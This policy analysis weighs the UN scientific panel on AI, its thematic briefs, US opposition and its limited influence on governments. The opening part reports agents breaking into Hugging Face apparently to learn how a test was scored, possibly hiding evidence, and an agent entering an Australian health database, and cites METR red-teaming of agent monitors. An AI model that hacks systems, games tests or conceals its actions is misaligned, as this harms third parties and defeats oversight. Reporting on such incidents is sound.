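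The panel gives two explanations for the incident. The default one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that today's training may give agents goals nobody intended, and that agents deliberately break safety rules and hide the evidence to pursue those goals. Both could be true, but they call for different responses. Better security measures would deal with carelessness, at least for now, but they might not stop an agent that understands them and plans around them.

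METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. They attacked another company in pursuit of this strange and quite narrow goal, so a desire for power isn't needed to explain what they did.

The brief distinguishes the observed incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, from the extrapolation that more capable agents could do the same to a power company and then prevent anyone from stopping them. The panel examines how the same mechanisms might work in such agents but does not predict a severe loss of control. It also does not treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. This is the right way to handle a question with so little data, although it leaves ministers without an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

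The press release is less carefully worded in places. If people overlooked basic cybersecurity, this incident is poor evidence for its claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", because nobody had properly applied that model. METR later found more basic gaps of this kind. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that when METR's tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its agents during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

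The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", because a failure at one company could spread across borders. At the UN, that phrase usually refers to states acting together against threats to peace, so it is a bold choice for a panel that is not allowed to examine military AI. The brief is more restrained about remedies. It reviews what other high-risk industries already do, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine.

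### The second brief and the 2027 report

The next brief, on capacity-building, is milder. The UN Innovation Network (UNIN), a group for UN staff, listed it on 20 November. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the main finding is that countries can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models. They do need people who understand AI, relevant data, and institutions able to test and govern AI. The panel's examples include national training programmes and shared computing facilities.

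It also describes a way for countries to deal with the language problem. Native speakers can help write test questions in their own language, and a health ministry can then check how well a model answers them before any patient uses it. This is cheap compared with building a model, and it would probably have caught the insecticide error in Tigrinya.

The panel's July list of possible briefs began with the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work, then moved to sectors such as space and finance. Neither of the two briefs it published is about the environment or children. The Hugging Face incident was a good reason to change the order, and the list was never meant to be complete, but the members had already held a "big discussion" about a brief on children.

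| Planned in Madrid or announced by July | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A report in time for the Geneva session | Published on 1 July |
| A section from each of the seven working groups | In the report |
| Thematic briefs on pressing issues | Two: AI agents and capacity-building |
| Briefs on child safety, the environment and governance instruments | None seems to have appeared |
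| Wider consultation with outside experts | Promised for later reports and briefs |
| A full annual report | Due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 |

At the end of the report, the panel says it held more than 60 online meetings and one "three-day in-person plenary meeting". That must be the Madrid meeting, which other accounts describe as lasting two days, so the members may have added a private working day. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from UN departments and agencies. This partly answers Britain's earlier question about outsiders' role in the drafting, but doesn't show what the rapporteurs wrote.

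The last page also lists the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without giving amounts. The list includes help in kind, so Spain's contribution may have been the Madrid meeting. The Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, once invested in Rappler, Ressa's news site, and gave up its stake in 2018. This past link is no reason to doubt the report, but the panel could easily have published the amounts.

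The panel lists seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, which leaves a lot for the 2027 report to cover. It does not know, for instance, whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, or how much AI would help someone deliberately cause a pandemic. Nobody measures AI's use of energy and water in a standard way, and there is little research on how millions of private conversations with chatbots collectively change a society. Other researchers will have to fill most of these gaps.

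The panel's members have more time, since the New York session is ten months after the Geneva one. But AI will have changed again by then. The preliminary report's figures run through May 2026. If the members stop collecting evidence in March 2027 and METR's latest trend continues, AI agents will by then complete software tasks about seven times as long as those in the preliminary report.

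## Whether the panel can influence governments

The panel has no power over governments, so it matters only if they use its evidence. By early December 2026, five months after the preliminary report, diplomats and ministers had mentioned the panel often, but no government seems to have changed a law or policy because of it. That is a short time, and the first full report is due in 2027. But even a good report may have little effect while the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, rejects the panel.

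### The hopeful argument

The case for expecting the panel to matter has four premises:

1. Governments lack shared evidence about AI.
2. A representative and independent panel can supply it.
3. Governments will accept what the panel finds.
4. Governments that accept the findings will act differently.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University made a hopeful case for the panel's influence in *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, which the Global Observatory published a month after the General Assembly created the panel. She called global technical consensus "a necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment to protect people from AI. Consensus probably helps, but "necessary" is too strong, since the Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. Even if consensus were necessary, it might not be enough, because governments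 could agree on all the evidence and still do nothing.

Poorer countries lack evidence about AI. Uganda's delegate told the Assembly on 19 June that developing countries don't have the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI, according to the United Nations transcript. Morocco's delegate said governments had so far got their knowledge of AI from the companies that make it.

The US government has more power over AI companies than any other government, and it needs the panel least. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five leading developers. The government can therefore learn things about unreleased models that the panel can't.

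Whether the panel can supply good evidence depends on what Tony Oweke, in his Council on Foreign Relations article, calls a "fragile equilibrium" between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments see a body as legitimate if it responds to their priorities and circumstances, while scientists find it credible if its methods are rigorous and it is free to report unwelcome findings. Governments damage the panel's credibility if they are too involved, but they may find its work irrelevant if they are not involved at all.

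Oweke thought the panel had an unusually hard task because it had to write its own rules of procedure, though he acknowledges that this also gave it a lot of freedom. The Assembly left the rules to a bureau of two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. Most of the members knew little about how the UN works, and they met mainly online. Governments can't judge the rules without seeing them, and the members do not seem to have published a full set, although Britain asked them in February to make their procedures public. Without a full set, it is harder for them to answer allegations about links to donors who financed AI companies, like those in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026).

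Spanish commentators seem to have written little about the panel's prospects. Around the time of the Madrid meeting, they focused mostly on Sánchez and his quarrel with technology companies.

### What the climate and biodiversity panels do differently

Supporters of the panel often compare it with the IPCC, and Oweke also compares it with IPBES, which assesses research on biodiversity and ecosystems. The three work quite differently:

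| | IPCC | IPBES | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments help to define them | Governments help to define them | The members, within the Assembly's mandate |
| Government approval | Governments review drafts and approve the summaries | Governments review drafts and approve the summaries | None |
| Length of cycle | Six to seven years | About three years | One year |
| Who writes the rules | A plenary of member states | A plenary of member states | The panel |

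Governments find it hard to disown a report they have approved. A minister whose officials accepted every sentence of an IPCC summary can't easily call it foreign propaganda. No government has approved the AI panel's findings, so any government can dismiss them with few consequences, and the panel has to earn acceptance in some other way.

The long cycles also allow extensive review. Oweke notes that the panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A serious mistake in the quickly written brief on the Hugging Face break-in would give governments that already distrust the panel a good excuse to ignore the next brief.

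### Where the comparison with climate fails

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, an early study of the problem by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, came out in August 2024, a month before UN member states agreed to create the panel. It cites climate change as evidence that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. It also points out that the many actors involved in AI differ in their interests, values and perceptions.

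Climate science has at least three advantages over AI research. One is that its subject changes slowly. A molecule of carbon dioxide traps as much heat now as it did in 1990, while a company may replace an AI model before researchers finish studying it. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, says Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the work for this reason. The UN would build consensus among governments on broad policy questions, and a separate organisation would report more quickly on extreme risks.

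Climate scientists can also collect their own data, since anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air. But only an AI company can see everything its model did in training. According to Tanner and colleagues, policy experts at a private meeting in July complained that outsiders see little of how companies manage risks internally, beyond what the companies publish.

The third advantage is that no government is competing to cause more global warming, even though governments argue over who should pay to limit it. Many governments do want more powerful AI than their rivals have. Such a government might accept that a risk is real and still refuse to slow down, because it expects its rivals to carry on.

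AI also has no single measure, like global average temperature, for which governments can set a target. Fournier-Tombs cites an MIT database that lists 1,600 AI risks. She suggests that the panel measure risk in a way it can repeat each year, because otherwise nobody will know whether policies are working. The panel does not seem to have published such a measure yet.

### The appointment vote

The American objection became formal in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The Assembly often makes such appointments without a vote, as it did at the same meeting when it appointed two people, one of them American, to a UN inspection body. But the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel, and the result was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, but absences are common, so this doesn't show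 that they opposed the panel.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, registered a "strong objection to the establishment of the [Panel] as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

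The words "as currently constituted" might suggest that the United States would accept a different panel. Her other arguments would apply to almost any UN body on AI.

The panel can't make rules, but its supporters hope that shared evidence will lead to shared rules. A government that opposes such rules therefore has a reason to oppose the panel's work.

Spain's reply may have confirmed that suspicion. Its delegate, who also spoke for Costa Rica, said AI makes countries so dependent on each other that no state can build the necessary governance frameworks alone. He quoted Sánchez: "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable." Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and asked for developing countries to have a fair role in AI governance. Mexico also regretted the vote and praised the balance of the list.

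China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran said it must hear from developing countries. Close American allies, including Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel, joined the EU's statement of support. The United States was therefore nearly alone, but the vote counted each country equally, and some countries have far more influence over AI companies than others.

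### What the panel can do without the United States

The United States has taken part in the process. It made no statement at the briefing on 19 June, but it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level".

In June, a month before the panel reported, President Trump signed an order under which companies can choose to give the US government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. The panel can't get that kind of access without the companies' consent, and the government doesn't have to share what it learns.

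The panel could still reach American companies through other governments. The EU can apply the panel's findings to any company that sells there, and American states can use them too. A good precedent is California's SB 53, which makes developers of the most advanced models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and which draws partly on Bengio's International AI Safety Report. The report's first full edition came out in January 2025, and California's governor signed the law eight months later.

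Scientists sometimes influence companies directly. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals responsible, announced it would stop producing them. But DuPont was developing substitutes it could sell, and governments, including the US government, had already signed a treaty to cut production. An AI company that slows down has no substitute product and may lose customers to a rival.

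The panel can still be useful despite American opposition. But for now, that opposition rules out a global agreement that binds the leading developers, which is the most ambitious hope.

### Two reports with the same chair

Governments already had an international assessment of AI before the panel existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has its secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 19 June the UK's delegate asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the report. Ressa asked to speak again just before the meeting ended and called it "an important source" for the panel.

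The two reports overlap considerably, with both covering disruption to jobs, biological risks, cyberattacks, deepfakes and effects on people's autonomy, according to Tanner and colleagues. Participants at the July meeting thought the reports had helped governments in different forums to converge on the same risks. That is useful, but a government shouldn't treat the reports as independent confirmation of each other, because if one relies on the other, it may repeat the other's mistakes.

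There is still a reasonable case for having both, because the panel covers a wider range of subjects, its members come from more parts of the world, and the General Assembly appointed them. Iran or Russia is more likely to accept a report from such a panel than one that a British government institute helps to produce.

Pouget and colleagues proposed a division of labour that would give each report a clear purpose, but the panel has not followed it. Its first thematic brief was a quick assessment of AI agents escaping human control, the kind of work the researchers wanted a separate body to do. The panel's name may have brought the incident to more governments' attention, but its members could have spent the time on subjects the safety report leaves out.

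The UN's involvement doesn't fully explain the American position either. On 3 February, shortly before the vote on the panel, TIME ran the headline "U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report", according to the references in the encyclopedia entry *International AI Safety Report*. That report is produced outside the UN, so moving the panel's work outside the UN would be unlikely to gain American support.

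### From accepting evidence to acting on it

The weakest of the four premises is that governments will act on evidence they accept. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. Yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Governments can therefore accept a scientific finding for decades and still do much less than it seems to call for, although emissions might have risen further without the IPCC.

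The record on biodiversity is similar. In 2019 IPBES reported that about a million species were at risk of extinction, and in 2022 governments agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. The report seems to have influenced what governments promised, but they had fully met none of their 20 previous global targets.

The EU's support for independent science on AI did not commit it to regulating faster. In Geneva, its representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. The same summer, the EU finalised a 16-month delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It had been negotiating the delay before the panel reported, and there were arguments for giving companies more time.

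Governments can make action more likely by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger it. Fournier-Tombs describes how the UN monitors hunger and how food insecurity above a set level can trigger aid to a country. Governments could agree, for instance, to require outside testing of any AI agent that scores above a set level on a test of hacking skills. The panel could report the scores without recommending the rule. But governments would first have to agree on the threshold, and their starting positions differ widely. Fournier-Tombs points out that countries that use little AI face less risk from it, and that countries that want to innovate quickly may tolerate more risk.

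Romania's delegate said on 19 June that "the panel is readier than member states are" to look at AI from different angles. Ressa made much the same point in an interview just before the Geneva session, carried in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). She said the UN was the body that could produce a multilateral solution, then asked, "will its Member States move?"

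### How the Geneva Dialogue used the report

The panel influences a government if the government would have acted differently without it. This is much harder to establish than a citation, which shows that someone knows of the report and perhaps that it supports what they already wanted.

The Geneva session on 6–7 July drew attention to the panel. Delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists an hour for the panel's report on the first morning, and CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026) called the presentation a central highlight of the day. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, cited panel co-chair Bengio when she told journalists that intelligence always comes with power, according to UN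 Transcripts' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Bengio had said much the same in front of her in June.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then summarised where governments' views were converging. They named four areas, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- The gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
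- Human rights, especially the protection of children
- The need for international cooperation

The first area includes the condition that countries build "capacity, not access alone". The panel had made almost the same point five days before the session, when it found that a country can have access to AI and still have no say in it. The wording may well have come from the panel's report, but governments already held this view. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the session, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

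None of the four areas concerns keeping control of AI systems or safeguards that fail to keep up, which the panel presents as its central warning. Governments had discussed safe and trustworthy AI in Geneva, and the summary mentions risks in general terms. But the governments mostly converged on points they had brought with them.

Participants at the July meeting were a little more positive. Several described the Dialogue as a glass half full. They thought the report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building, and more than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The participants spoke anonymously, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them had helped to organise the Dialogue.

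### The record since Geneva

In September, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Most of that rise is obviously due to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two months after the earlier session, rather than to the panel.

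Two days after the panel's first brief came out, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The meeting is the best candidate so far for an example of the panel's influence, because it covered the same subject as the brief and the Center on International Cooperation lists the brief as part of the meeting's background. But France called the meeting while it held the Council's presidency, and governments had known about the Hugging Face break-in since July. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. News like that probably worries ministers more than any scientific brief does.

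The meeting also showed that the American position had changed little. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has more power in the Council than in the Assembly because it can veto any Council resolution.

The most concrete result of the week was a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. In July, participants at the policy meeting had doubted that the Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues. They were partly right, but the two countries cooperated directly with each other, and there is no sign that the panel played a part.

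Some evidence suggests that governments have also influenced the panel. China asked in February for the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, the Group of 77 and China asked for more of it in June, and governments ranked it first before Geneva. In November the panel made it the subject of its second brief. The members may have chosen it on scientific grounds, and responding to what governments need is part of Oweke's idea of legitimacy. Governments' influence on the panel's topics would become a problem only if it began to extend to the findings.

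No national law seems to cite the panel so far, and the co-chairs do not seem to have briefed the General Assembly again since June. The precedent of California's law suggests it is too early to conclude much from this, and a civil servant may use a report without citing it. Better evidence of influence would be a health ministry adopting the panel's method for testing AI in local languages, or a government dropping a planned measure because the panel found no support for it.

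The panel may also outlast the Global Dialogue, its main audience. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If governments do not extend the Dialogue, the panel will continue for almost two years after that session.
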